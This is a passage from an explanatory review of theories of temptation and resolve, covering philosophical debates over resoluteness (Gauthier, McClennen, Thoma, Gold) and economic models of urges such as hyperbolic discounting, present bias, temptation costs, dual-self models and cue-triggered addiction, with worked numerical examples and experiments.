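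The early farmer could get help if he sincerely promised to return it. Gauthier thinks he can promise sincerely only if he expects to have a reason to keep his word. He therefore needs a procedure for deciding that doesn't simply follow his preferences when it is time to help. Under Gauthier's procedure, he may break the promise only if keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

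The same procedure applies to a resolution. Without one, the viewer would have been sophisticated and watched nothing. Even after the first episode, she prefers watching one episode to watching none. Keeping her resolution therefore leaves her better off than she would have been without it, so she should stop.

Howard Sobel objects that Gauthier's view makes actions rational as if by magic. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, reports the objection but is more sympathetic to Gauthier, because ordinary agreements seem to work this way. If someone accepts thirty dollars in advance to mow a neighbour's lawn for ten weeks, people don't usually think he is irrational for mowing it.

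Gauthier later expressed some doubt about treating a resolution like a promise, and in 1997 he proposed a different procedure for dealing with temptation. The viewer may want another episode today and still prefer to watch only one tomorrow. Gauthier calls preferences about such distant choices "vanishing point" preferences, and thinks she should also follow them when the choice is close.

### Thoma's objection

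An agent is instrumentally rational if she takes good means to her ends. Decision theorists usually judge this by how she ranks the outcomes, and Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, adds that standard decision theory gives priority to the time of decision. If both assumptions are right, the viewer's ranking after the first episode sets the standard for what she does next. Thoma argues that Gauthier's case for resoluteness would then fail.

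The farmers keep the same rankings throughout, so it makes sense to ask which procedure serves those rankings best. The viewer's ranking changes after the first episode. At the start, she thinks the best procedure has her stop after one episode. Afterward, she would prefer a procedure that let her plan to watch two and then do so. Gauthier asks her to follow the procedure she considers best, but by then she no longer considers his the best.

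Vanishing point preferences don't remove the difficulty. The tempted viewer would rather stop every day than give in every day, but she currently ranks a rule that allows an exception this afternoon above both. To reject that rule, she would have to want to treat similar choices alike, and instrumental rationality doesn't require her to want that. Someone might reply that people who never make exceptions do better in life. The viewer could agree and still make an exception this once.

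Arif Ahmed has tried to close this loophole by appealing only to what the viewer prefers while tempted. As Pettigrew explains, Ahmed thinks that stopping today may be evidence that she will also stop on later days, which she wants even while tempted. Evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence for as well as what it causes, might then favour stopping. Causal decision theory would favour it only if stopping today made her more likely to stop in future. Ahmed's argument also needs a long series of similar choices, so it does not apply to someone taking her last coffee break before retirement, or to the woman, who can resign from her job only once.

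### The person as a team

Thoma reads McClennen as appealing to cooperation between successive selves. On this reading, each self has a reason to do her part in the plan because each gains from keeping it, just as two farmers each gain from exchanging help. Thoma doubts that the comparison works, however one thinks of the selves.

If the earlier self and the tempted self are separate people, the tempted self never agreed to anything. Suppose the early farmer harvests half his field, takes a rest, and comes back to find that his neighbour has done the other half unasked. It might be kind to return the favour, but unless he cares about being kind, refusing is no instrumental mistake. If the selves are stages of one person, she has simply changed her mind. If the neighbour came to dislike the early farmer and preferred to harvest alone, it would be bizarre for the early farmer to insist on helping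 him. McClennen's argument requires the tempted self to be close enough to the earlier one for the resolution to count as her own, but not so close that the new preferences replace the old ones. Thoma doesn't see how both could be true.

Gold replies with a theory of "team reasoning", which Michael Bacharach developed independently of Gold and Robert Sugden. A member of a team asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. Similarly, a person's momentary self can ask what would be best for the person over time. Team reasoning takes more than caring about later selves. A student who needs a minimum number of hours of revision to pass an exam, but expects to skip most of them, may see no point in revising tonight, even if she cares about all her selves equally. If she reasoned as part of a team, she would ask which plan gets her through the exam and do tonight's share.

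Gold thinks Thoma's problem arises from treating two relationships as one. As a momentary self, the viewer has new preferences that replace the old ones. But the person this self belongs to has a separate ranking, which doesn't change during the coffee break. If the tempted self identifies with the person, she has a reason to stop even after she has reopened the question. A resolution can help then, because remembering it may remind her that she is part of a longer life. Holton's account, by contrast, offers her little once she has begun to reconsider.

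Pettigrew makes a similar proposal, comparing a person to an activist group whose members take turns leading. Each leader may give her own preferences extra weight, but she has to give some weight to everyone else's. Suppose the viewer's selves before and after the temptation each prefer one episode to two by 10 points, while her tempted self prefers two by 6. If the tempted self's preference counts double, she should stop after one episode, by 20 points to 12. If it counts four times as much, she should watch the second, by 24 to 20.

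The verdict also depends on how many selves are counted. If every calm hour of the week counts as a separate self, the calm selves will together outweigh almost any urge, and Pettigrew's proposal then comes close to dismissing urges because they are brief. Thoma would also ask why the present self has to give weight to the others. An agent may not care what she used to prefer or will prefer later, and in Thoma's view instrumental rationality can't require her to.

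Gold concedes much of this. Instrumental rationality takes an agent's ends as given, but the momentary self and the person have different ends, so it cannot determine which of them she should identify with. Gold therefore accepts that giving in and resisting can both be instrumentally rational. She bases the claim that people ought to resist on other considerations, such as long-term projects that make sense only for someone who sees herself as lasting, or Bratman's end of self-government. Her theory explains how the viewer could rationally stop without showing that continuing would be irrational.

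### Thoma's dilemma

So far the viewer's preferences have set the standard. Thoma then considers dropping that assumption. Perhaps a preference only summarizes an agent's underlying desires and concerns, in which case the summary could be wrong. She thinks this gives the defenders of resoluteness a choice between two unwelcome possibilities:

- The viewer's underlying concerns change with the temptation. The standard still shifts, and the objections to McClennen and Gauthier apply as before.
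- Her underlying concerns stay the same and favour one episode throughout. She should then stop simply because stopping serves them best, and nobody needs a theory of procedures or cooperating selves to explain why.

Thoma allows one exception. The viewer's concerns may not settle how to rank watching one episode against watching two, so either ranking would summarize them fairly. If she switches between the rankings, she may end up watching nothing, which both rankings place below watching one episode. In this case, an argument about procedures does give her a reason to pick one ranking and stick to it.

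Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, gives more reasons to think that preferences can be mistaken. People usually form a preference near the end of deliberation, after considering what they like and dislike about each option, and they can make mistakes when combining these attitudes. Someone might also prefer an option that she herself regards as worse in one respect and better in none. If preferences set the standard, she would be required to choose that option, which seems absurd. Thoma adds, as a weaker point, that economists who try to help people pursue their own ends already treat some of their actual preferences as mistakes.

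Pettigrew groups Thoma with Mele. On Mele's view, the viewer's motivation shifts while her judgment stays the same. But Thoma's account can also cover a viewer who sincerely judges that watching a second episode would be best, though she is wrong by the standard of what she cares about.

One could resist the dilemma by denying that a shifting standard is fatal. In her objections, Thoma judges what the viewer does at each time by the viewer's standard at that time. But in her 2024 article, Thoma also considers rules that apply to a whole series of choices, and discusses Quinn's "self-torturer", who can keep accepting more money for a little more pain. He prefers each increase to staying where he is, but he would rather have no pain and no money than be rich and in agony. A rule for the whole series can forbid him to end up in agony, even though he would get there by following his preference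 at every step.

A similar rule might forbid the viewer to end up with any outcome that she ranks below some other available outcome at all three times. It would rule out watching nothing, because she always ranks one episode higher, but it would allow watching two episodes, which she ranks first in the middle of the break. The sophisticated agent, who watches nothing, would therefore violate the rule, while the naive agent, who watches two, would not. This is not the result that defenders of resoluteness wanted.

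A more radical option is to start from actions that take time. Andreou, in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, shares Sergio Tenenbaum's concern that standard theories neglect such actions. Someone who takes this approach could say that the viewer is still getting her afternoon's work done, even while she most prefers to watch a second episode. That would help only if she hadn't given up the work.

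The best reply to Thoma concerns the other half of the dilemma. Even if stable concerns make it right to stop, the viewer still has to work out what they favour while a temptation distorts her view. Her situation is like the farmers', because the standard stays constant and she can ask which procedure serves it best. Suppose her ranking reflects her concerns nine times in ten at the start of a break but only six times in ten after an episode, and the errors are independent. When the two rankings disagree about whether to stop, the earlier one is six times as likely to be right, so she does better to keep her resolution unless she has learned something new.

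Gauthier's idea is still useful here as advice for people who can misread their own concerns. It doesn't explain what makes stopping right, so Thoma is correct that it isn't needed for that. She could accept the advice, since she thinks the remaining difficulty is how people can be motivated to do what is rational.

The advice also depends on the calm ranking being more reliable, which is not always the case. Thoma takes an example from Andreou of a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her preference during labour may better represent what she cares about than her earlier one did.

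### Preference or distortion

Thoma suggests that when a preference soon switches back, this may be evidence that the agent never gave up her original goal and was only temporarily confused. But it can't be more than evidence, because a thirsty person's preference for water also disappears once she has drunk some, and nobody thinks that thirst distorted it. It also doesn't matter that the viewer could foresee the change, since people can predict at breakfast that they will want lunch.

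A better test is whether the agent's attitudes to particular features of her options support her ranking. Thoma takes these attitudes to be the true standard. Suppose that after one episode the viewer cares about her work as much as before and expects no more enjoyment from a second episode than she did at the start. Then nothing she cares about supports her new ranking, so it is a mistake. But if the first episode was far better than she expected, the new ranking may be correct, because she has learned something about the series.

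The hard case is a viewer who, for half an hour, simply cares less about her work. Anger may do the same to the woman on Tuesday, making her self-respect matter more to her than her mortgage. Her preference for resigning would then accurately reflect what she cares about at that moment. Someone who still calls it a distortion has to explain why the importance she gives these things when calm should count for more. Thoma's test doesn't explain this, and it gives a clear result mainly when none of the agent's concerns support the preference.

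Another approach is to ask what caused the new ranking. A preference seems suspect if the viewer has it only because the next episode has started playing automatically. But Andreou, in a chapter that Pettigrew summarizes, argues that temptation can come from a mechanism that is working well. People have many competing desires, and a good system for making decisions would satisfy each in turn, but would also satisfy one out of turn if an unusually good opportunity arose. This means that a sudden switch in the viewer's ranking needn't be a malfunction, though it doesn't show that the second episode is worth watching.

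### An agent who deliberates without cost

These answers have different implications for an idealized agent. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (Ferrero 2012) uses Bratman's term "frictionless deliberators" for agents who can deliberate instantly with full information. If what matters to such an agent stays the same, she doesn't need to settle questions in advance, because she can work out what to do at every moment and get the same answer, even if she has forgotten her earlier intention.

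Kenny Easwaran and Reuben Stern reach a related conclusion about ordinary people. As Pettigrew reports, they argue that rationality can't forbid someone to reconsider a question if doing so would take almost no effort. In their example, reconsidering even saves the person from boredom. The other reason not to reconsider is that temptation might distort the answer, but that reason wouldn't apply to an ideal agent who never misread her own concerns.

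If the tempted viewer's ranking is a mistake in summing up her concerns, an ideal agent wouldn't make it. She might feel drawn to the second episode, but she would still rank watching one episode above watching two, and she wouldn't need a resolution to decide what to do.

If the ranking reflects a real change in what she cares about, being able to deliberate instantly and effortlessly won't help her. Ferrero treats an unstable standpoint as a separate problem from the time and effort deliberation takes, and an agent can have either problem without the other. The ideal agent would foresee the change perfectly, and if she always chose by her present concerns, she would leave the television off. An ordinary person who underestimated her temptation might at least start the first episode and, with some luck, manage to stop.

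On Gold's account, the ideal agent's choice depends on whether she identifies with her momentary self or with the person over time. She could instantly work out what follows from either point of view, but she couldn't use instrumental reasoning to choose between them.

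## Economic models that include the urge

The arguments about resoluteness assume that the viewer's ranking changes but don't explain why. Economists have tried to explain such changes with models precise enough to predict choices. Their models differ on what an urge is: the extra value a reward has when it is close, the unpleasantness of turning something down, the interest of a short-sighted part of the person, or a malfunction that bypasses her deliberation.

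### Rewards that gain value as they come closer

In the standard theory, a person discounts a reward by the same proportion for each day she has to wait. Suppose she halves a reward's value for each day. She prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow, which is worth only 50 to her today. If both rewards were five days further off, she would halve both values five more times and still prefer the smaller reward. A constant discount rate can make her impatient, but it can't make her change her mind as the rewards get closer.

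The psychiatrist George Ainslie rejects the constant rate. Ainslie (2005), in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, is concerned with why people give in to temptations and how they sometimes control them. He thinks that people and other animals discount hyperbolically, so that a reward's value climbs steeply just before it arrives. The usual formula, in a form that the psychologist James Mazur proposed in 1987, is:

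V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the reward's present value, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1 and D is in days. Then 60 now is worth 60, while 100 tomorrow is worth 100/2, or 50, so she takes the 60. Five days earlier, the 60 was worth 60/6, or 10, and the 100 was worth 100/7, or about 14.3, so she preferred to wait for the 100. Her ranking reverses when the smaller reward is half a day away.

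This is a preference reversal, a temporary switch in the ranking of two options. On this account, an urge is the steep part of the curve, and having one requires no reasoning. Ainslie found in 1974 that when both rewards were still some time away, pigeons were more likely to choose the larger, later one if doing so kept them from facing the choice again closer to the rewards.

The formula fits the dessert trolley better than it fits the woman with the difficult manager. She could have had the relief of resigning just as quickly on Monday, so its nearness cannot explain why she felt the urge on Tuesday. To fit her case, the theorist has to add that the humiliation increased A, the amount of relief, and the formula doesn't explain how humiliation does that.

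### One choice that settles many

Ainslie thinks people often resist temptation by treating one choice as settling a whole series of choices, which he calls bundling. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone lying in bed on a wet morning when she had planned to go jogging. If she considers only the next hour, staying in bed is more pleasant. But she may see today's choice as the best evidence of whether she will jog tomorrow and next week, and then her fitness is also at stake.

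Suppose that she faces the choice between 60 now and 100 a day later every five days, and believes that whatever she does today she will do every time. With k still at 1, she can add up the present values of each series:

| Choices settled at once | Always the smaller reward | Always the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

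From the fifth choice on, she prefers the larger rewards. Bundling has added distant rewards to the comparison, and she ranks those as she would when calm. It hasn't weakened the urge, since the nearest 60 is still worth 60 to her. Bundling wouldn't change the choice of someone who discounted at a constant rate, because she would rank every pair in the series the same way.

The result depends heavily on what she believes about her later choices. Taking the larger reward today loses her 10 in present value, and the four later choices together gain her about 11. If she thinks that holding out today raises her chance of holding out each later time by only 50 percentage points, the expected gain falls to 5.5. She would then need a series of sixteen choices for holding out today to be worthwhile.

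People can also exclude a choice from the series. The economist Thomas Schelling, drawing on his own struggle to quit smoking, described a smoker who agrees to pay a fine whenever his family catches him and then arranges solitary trips out of town. A jogger who stays in bed on her birthday may still be keeping to her rule, but she can find another special occasion whenever she wants an exception. Thoma's viewer, who wanted an exception just for this afternoon, would likewise be excluding one choice from the series.

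Ainslie and colleagues tested bundling in a laboratory by comparing people's choices between smaller, sooner sums of real money and larger, later ones when the choices formed a series and when they did not. The design separated bundling from the effects of committing in advance and of larger sums. They found strong support for bundling, and they argue that the only good evidence until then had come from rats, because the two earlier experiments on people were flawed. But sums of money arouse little craving, so the experiment does not show that people can bundle while they badly want a cigarette.

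### Present bias

Many economists use a simpler formula, which David Laibson introduced in 1997. A person discounts future rewards at a constant rate, δ, and then multiplies the value of any reward that isn't immediate by a second factor, β. If β is below 1, she has a present bias. Suppose β is 0.58 and she otherwise doesn't mind waiting. Then 100 tomorrow is worth 58 to her, so she takes 60 today. If both rewards are in the future, β reduces them equally and she prefers the 100. In Ainslie's curve, the bias toward a reward grows gradually as it approaches, whereas in Laibson's formula it appears only when the reward becomes immediate.

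In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) asked whether an option is most tempting when it is both immediate and certain. In most experiments on present bias, participants make many choices and the experimenter carries out one at random, so each choice is unlikely to take effect. Reddinger estimated a β of 0.58 for people making a choice that was certain to take effect.

Reddinger recruited workers from an online marketplace for small jobs and asked them to divide about half an hour of dull work, counting the zeros in strings of sixteen digits, between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They chose how to divide it on the Monday before, and again on the first Wednesday, when the work was imminent. A present-biased person would put off more work on Wednesday than she had planned to on Monday. One group knew by Wednesday that the choice they were about to make would be carried out, while in another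 group each choice had a one-in-ten chance of being carried out.

When the choice was certain to count, people gave next week's effort only 58% of the weight they gave to that day's, a β of 0.58. The estimate of β rose to 0.68 when the choice had a one in two chance of counting, 0.92 at one in five, and 1.01, meaning no present bias, at one in ten. The difference between certainty and one in ten is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between certainty and one in two could be.

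But the conditions also differed in how many choices could count each day. People in the certain condition had one, while those with a one-in-ten chance had five, so people in the certain condition may have thought harder about the one that mattered. A similar experiment with students, which also carried out one choice at random, found a β of 0.89, and a review of studies using this kind of allocation task put the average for effort between 0.90 and 0.99. The figure of 0.58 is therefore unusually low, and it comes from one experiment that only 180 people completed.

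Reddinger also cites earlier evidence that supports this. In a 1995 study, 82% of people said they would take $50 immediately over $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being made, the figures were 39% and 33%. The money was hypothetical, which is one reason Reddinger used real work.

β describes a pattern of choices, and nobody in Reddinger's experiment reported a felt pull. Putting off a boring task may involve an urge to do something else, or merely a preference for an easier afternoon. If urges do contribute, the result suggests that an urge loses much of its influence when the person knows that her choice probably won't take effect.

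### Resisting as a cost

In discounting models, an option that a person turns down has no effect on her. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) starts from the observation that turning something down can be unpleasant. In its example, a woman who isn't hungry in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch, but at lunchtime she craves a hamburger. In the morning she has to decide which menu to face later, and she could choose a vegetarian restaurant. The paper cites the economist George Loewenstein's work on "visceral" influences such as this craving.

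They give each option two scores. The first, u, is how good it is by the ranking she would use if she could commit herself in advance, and the second, v, is how tempting it is. A menu A is then worth:

U(A) = max[u + v] − max v

The value of a menu is the highest combined score of any option on it, minus the temptation score of its most tempting option. In an invented example, a salad has a u of 10 and a v of 1, while a burger has a u of 6 and a v of 4.

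| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Burger only | 10 | 4 | 6 |

With both on the menu, she orders the salad, because its combined score is 11 and the burger's is 10. But the menu is worth only 7 to her, because resisting the burger subtracts 3, the difference between the two temptation scores. In the morning she would give up to 3 to have the burger taken off the menu, even though she knows she won't order it.

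If the burger's v rises above 5, she orders it. At 6, for instance, resisting would subtract 5 and leave her with 5 from the salad, so she does better with the burger, which is worth 6. The menu's value to her stays at 6 however high v goes, so an irresistible urge is no worse for her than one she can barely resist.

So the woman weighs the unpleasantness of resisting the urge along with everything else. She does not have to think that craving a burger is a reason to eat one. She can disown the craving, as Frankfurt recommends, and still count how unpleasant it is to resist. But on this account akrasia is impossible, because she gives in only when the unpleasantness of resisting outweighs the benefit.

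Gul and Pesendorfer show that a person's choices between menus fit their formula exactly when they satisfy four conditions. Three are adapted from ordinary decision theory. The fourth, set betweenness, is that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes a menu combining them no more than A and no less than B. A person who never felt tempted would judge every menu by its best option, so she would like the combined menu exactly as much as A.

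Under this condition, only the most tempting option matters, so a burger and a slice of cake together are no harder to resist than the more tempting of the two on its own. The condition can fail, and Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate and that a person might not know in advance which of them she will feel. They set these possibilities aside to keep their model close to the standard one.

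Gul and Pesendorfer also contrast their agent with the one that the economist Robert Strotz described in 1955, whose preferences change between morning and lunchtime. For Strotz, taking the burger away helps the morning self but harms the lunchtime self, so there is no clear gain. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent keeps the same preferences all day, and they already allow for the craving she will have, so removing the burger clearly makes her better off. If resisting were impossibly hard, she would always choose the most tempting option and behave just as Strotz's agent does.

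### Two selves with different horizons

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, describe the same kind of struggle as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Each short-run self lasts one period and cares about nothing beyond it. All the selves agree on how pleasant cake is and differ only in how much they care about what happens later.

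In each period the long-run self moves first and decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants, but it lowers the well-being of both selves. The short-run self then does whatever it now most wants. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if one person maximized her long-run well-being minus the loss from self-control. They also accept an interpretation of the two selves as subsystems of one mind.

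The long-run self can avoid the effort of self-control by deciding when nothing tempting is at hand. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a person decides at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. She can't spend money at the bank, so her short-run self doesn't mind what she decides. She takes exactly what she thinks it right to spend and spends it all, without having to restrain herself. If she unexpectedly wins a small sum at the club, she spends that too, because saving it isn't worth the effort, but she saves part of a large enough win.

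The simplest version of this model fits Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions. Fudenberg and Levine depart from them by arguing that each additional unit of self-control costs more than the last. Suppose the cost is the square of the pleasure a person gives up. Refusing a dessert that would bring 3 units of pleasure costs 9, and so does refusing a cigarette that would bring 3. Refusing them on different days costs 18 in total, but refusing both at the same dinner means giving up 6 units at once, which costs 36. If the marginal cost were constant, the total would be the same in both cases.

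Fudenberg and Levine's main evidence is an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999). People memorized a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way to another room. With the desserts in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. When the experimenters showed photographs instead, the figures were 45% and 42%, too close to count as a difference. Fudenberg and Levine infer that memorizing and self-control draw on the same limited resource, so doing one makes the other harder.

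A cost that simply grew with the number of digits would explain this result equally well, as they admit. They prefer a rising marginal cost because it also fits the disputed experiments on tired willpower, and because it makes a further prediction. Imagine someone choosing between broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream, with these invented values:

| Option | Immediate pleasure | Value overall, before any cost of control |
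|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0 | 12 |
| Frozen yogurt | 2 | 7 |
| Ice cream | 4 | 1 |

If only broccoli and yogurt are available, choosing broccoli means giving up 2 units of pleasure. This lowers broccoli's value by 4, to 8, which is still more than yogurt's 7. When ice cream is added, choosing broccoli means giving up 4 units, which lowers its value by 16, to −4. Yogurt's value falls by 4, to 3, which is more than ice cream's 1. Adding ice cream therefore makes her switch from broccoli to yogurt, even though she doesn't choose the ice cream. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, adding ice cream would lower the value of every other option by the same amount, so she would stay with broccoli.

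Many compromises may come about this way. A person who feels a strong urge to resign might resist it but still send an angry email that she wouldn't have considered on a calmer day.

The 2006 model also implies that if refusing the dessert and the cigarette together costs 36, refusing them a moment apart should cost only 18, provided that the two moments fall in different periods. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, call this implausible and add a mental resource that reflects how much self-control a person has recently used, so that the second refusal is still costly a moment later. They also let the short-run self look slightly beyond the present. In the revised model, separating temptations helps only if the person has time to recover between them.

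A rising marginal cost of self-control could also explain Reddinger's result. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine (2011) had already predicted fewer preference reversals when rewards are less likely. Suppose that resisting an urge brings someone a long-run benefit of 10 but means giving up 4 units of immediate pleasure, and that the self-control cost is the square of the pleasure given up. The cost is 16, so she gives in. If her choice has only a one-in-ten chance of being carried out, the expected benefit falls to 1 and the expected pleasure given up falls to 0.4. The cost falls to 0.16, so she resists. With a constant marginal cost, the benefit and the cost would both fall to a tenth, and her choice would not change.

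Reddinger's figures fit this pattern and are hard to explain with a constant β. But even when no temptation is involved, people tend to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, and that tendency could have produced the same figures without any cost of self-control.

### Urges as malfunctions

In all these models, agents who give in get something they value. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, think that addicts often don't. Their model has three premises: addicts frequently use drugs by mistake, past use makes people more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and addicts understand this about themselves and try to manage it.

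In this model, a person is in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode, she considers all her options and their consequences, including how likely each is to put her in the hot mode later. A cue, such as a bar where she used to drink, can switch her into the hot mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. The hot mode bypasses her deliberation rather than outweighing or distorting it.

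She can still deliberate beforehand. Suppose that a man who has given up drinking passes his old bar on the way home, and that a relapse would do him 50 units of harm. If the sight of the bar has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a relapse, the expected harm of walking past is 5 units, and he should take a detour if its inconvenience amounts to only 2. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected harm is only 1 unit and he should walk past. If he then relapses, he was still right to take that route, though drinking was a mistake. Each relapse also makes him more sensitive to the bar, so the detour may be worth taking next time. The possibility of an urge can therefore change what he does even on evenings when he never feels it, as it did for the sophisticated viewer who left the television off.

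Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, say that people sometimes take addictive substances rationally and sometimes because a cue has triggered a mistake, and that both can happen with the same substance. They concluded from brain research that such cues interfere with how people make decisions.

The hot mode is most plausible when the act is quick. Someone who finishes the glass in front of him may not have deliberated at all. But a man who checks his wallet, finds a cash machine and chooses a bar where nobody knows him has reasoned competently about how to get a drink, so the cue can have bypassed only his deliberation about whether to drink.

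In a later model, from *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a cue gives the person's hot self more weight in the decision rather than complete control, and the cold self keeps the remaining weight. The model covers gifts and risky choices as well as consumption. For example, a picture of a starving child can arouse a desire to give money. It would be strange to call the donation a malfunction just because a picture prompted it, so we have to ask whether a cue caused a choice separately from whether the choice was a mistake.

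The answer to the second question is an assumption in these models. Bernheim and Rangel judge a person's life by her cold preferences. Fudenberg and Levine judge it by the well-being of the long-run self, because that self has the same tastes as the short-run selves and cares about all of them. Someone with a present bias has no comparable long-run self, and economists who use β disagree about which of her rankings to respect. None of this would persuade Thoma, who asks why the calm ranking should set the standard.

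### Telling the models apart

All of these models allow a person to plan one thing and do another, so a broken plan is not evidence for one model over the others. They differ more in their predictions about the options a person turns down and what makes her give in.

| Model | Will she pay to remove an option she is sure to refuse? | What makes her more likely to give in? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting and present bias | No | The reward comes closer |
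| Gul and Pesendorfer | Yes | The option becomes more tempting |
| Fudenberg and Levine, with rising costs | Yes | The option becomes more tempting, or she has other things to resist or remember |
| Bernheim and Rangel | No | She meets a cue to which past use has sensitized her |

Paying to remove an option that one wouldn't choose is the clearest sign that resisting it is unpleasant. But a woman who pays to keep burgers off the menu may not be sure she would resist them, and may only be guarding against a lapse. An experimenter could measure how often people like her give in. Suppose that she orders the burger one time in fifty, and that each lapse leaves her worse off by 4, the difference between the salad's u and the burger's. Removing that risk is then worth 0.08 to her. If she pays 3, fear of a lapse can't be the main reason, though she may also want to avoid her friends' teasing.

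A refusal to pay is harder to interpret, because many people may underestimate how strong their cravings will be. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that a person knows in the morning how strong her craving will be at lunchtime. Economists who work with β allow for mistakes by distinguishing a person's actual present bias from the bias she expects. Like the naive viewer, someone who expects none sees no point in paying for protection.

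Offering people a reward for resisting an urge while they feel it would test Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode. If the burger's v is 6, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent orders the burger, which has a combined score of 12. An extra 2 for choosing the salad raises the salad's combined score to 13, so she orders the salad instead. A person in the hot mode would ignore the offer. If people who are clearly craving something respond to modest rewards for abstaining, the craving has not completely shut down their deliberation.

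Heidhues and Strack (2019) prove in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* that the timing of people's actions can't reveal present bias without further assumptions. Someone who puts off their taxes until the last day may seem present-biased, but a perfectly consistent person may also wait, hoping that tomorrow will be less busy. Even an observer who knew the exact chance that someone would finish on each day before the deadline could explain the pattern with any degree of present bias by adjusting his guess about how the burden of the task varies. In one of their examples, the person has no present bias, but an analyst who guesses wrongly about the burden estimates a β anywhere between 0.56 and 0.82.

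Heidhues and Strack also show that if the costs and benefits of finishing vary at random from day to day without any trend, a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline. Yet some students set themselves earlier deadlines, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the students know they procrastinate. According to Heidhues and Strack, these students either don't fit the β model or expect their circumstances to change. A cost model might offer another explanation, since someone who finds it tiring to resist putting off an essay every evening could welcome fewer such evenings.

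Choices alone cannot show whether there are two selves. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to derive rising marginal costs of self-control for a single agent, and Fudenberg and Levine accept a single-agent reading of their own model. Some researchers have therefore turned to brain scans. *Dual or unitary system?* (Rustichini, 2008) describes experiments by Samuel McClure and colleagues that compared choices involving an immediate reward with choices between delayed ones. The researchers expected immediate rewards to engage the limbic system, which they linked to short-run preferences, and found support for this with both money and primary rewards. But a single system that valued immediate rewards more highly might also be more active when one was on offer, which weakens the scans as evidence for two selves.

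## Experiments on whether urges change judgment or defeat it

A woman who craves a burger may order it against her judgment, or because the craving has changed her judgment. Brain scans and choices do not show which, because they do not show what a tempted person thinks as she gives in.

To tell these apart, an experimenter has to find out what she judges best from something other than what she orders. He could ask her to rank the two dishes before the craving starts, again while she feels it, and again after she has ordered:

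- If she ranks the salad first every time but orders the burger, the urge has defeated her judgment.
- If she switches to the burger before she orders, the urge has changed her judgment.
- If she switches only afterwards, she is probably justifying what she has done.

He would also have to ask her which dish she judges best, all things considered. He couldn't learn this from hearing her call the burger unhealthy, predict that she will order it, or say how much she would enjoy it.

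### Visceral factors

Much of this research starts from the work on visceral influences that Gul and Pesendorfer cite. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and drug cravings together as "visceral factors". A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how desirable other things are. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive.

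Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors, such as hunger and sleepiness, from tastes, which he takes to be stored information about how desirable things are. A taste for barbecued chicken changes slowly, while hunger comes and goes with circumstances. He thinks people handle weak visceral factors sensibly, as when someone who is slightly sleepy leaves work early. They struggle with moderate ones, and may put the alarm clock across the room to make themselves get up. When visceral factors are extreme, people may not decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

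Loewenstein makes the idea of defeat more exact by giving each option two values. Its actual value is implied by what the person does, and its desired value is what she regards as in her own interest. A dessert with a desired value of 3 might have an actual value of 4 when she is slightly hungry and 9 when she is ravenous. He proposes that this gap grows as a visceral factor, such as hunger, gets stronger, but that a factor she only expects to feel later produces hardly any gap. He adds that people underestimate how much visceral factors will affect them and later forget how much they did.

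Loewenstein supports this with a 1984 study of childbirth by Jay Christensen-Szalanski. Most of the women said beforehand that they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, and most changed their minds once labour began. If they had simply been discounting hyperbolically, some should have changed their minds shortly before labour, but none did. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds. This is good evidence that the pain itself mattered, not just its nearness. But a woman who asks for anaesthesia may well judge it best by then, so the study doesn't show that the pain defeated her judgment.

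The theory is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Loewenstein says that people often act against their interests while fully aware that they are doing so, and he mentions people with phobias, who know that what they fear is harmless. But he also says that strong visceral factors narrow people's attention to themselves, the present and whatever would bring relief. Someone who can think only about food is likely to misjudge how much other things matter. The evidence for this narrowing is uneven. Neal, Pepper and colleagues accept that food strongly captures people's attention but say there is only weak evidence that hunger increases the effect.

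### Children waiting for a sweet

Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller studied children who could immediately have a sweet they liked less or wait for one they liked more. When a child had rated the two sweets nearly equal, temptation tended to lower her rating of the sweet she was waiting for. This is the main experimental support for Holton's claim that temptation usually works through judgment shift.

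In a 2009 review of Holton's book, the philosopher Joshua May objects that the children devalued the sweet they preferred but didn't come to prefer the other one. He concludes that the experiment doesn't show that people who give in typically judge giving in to be best.

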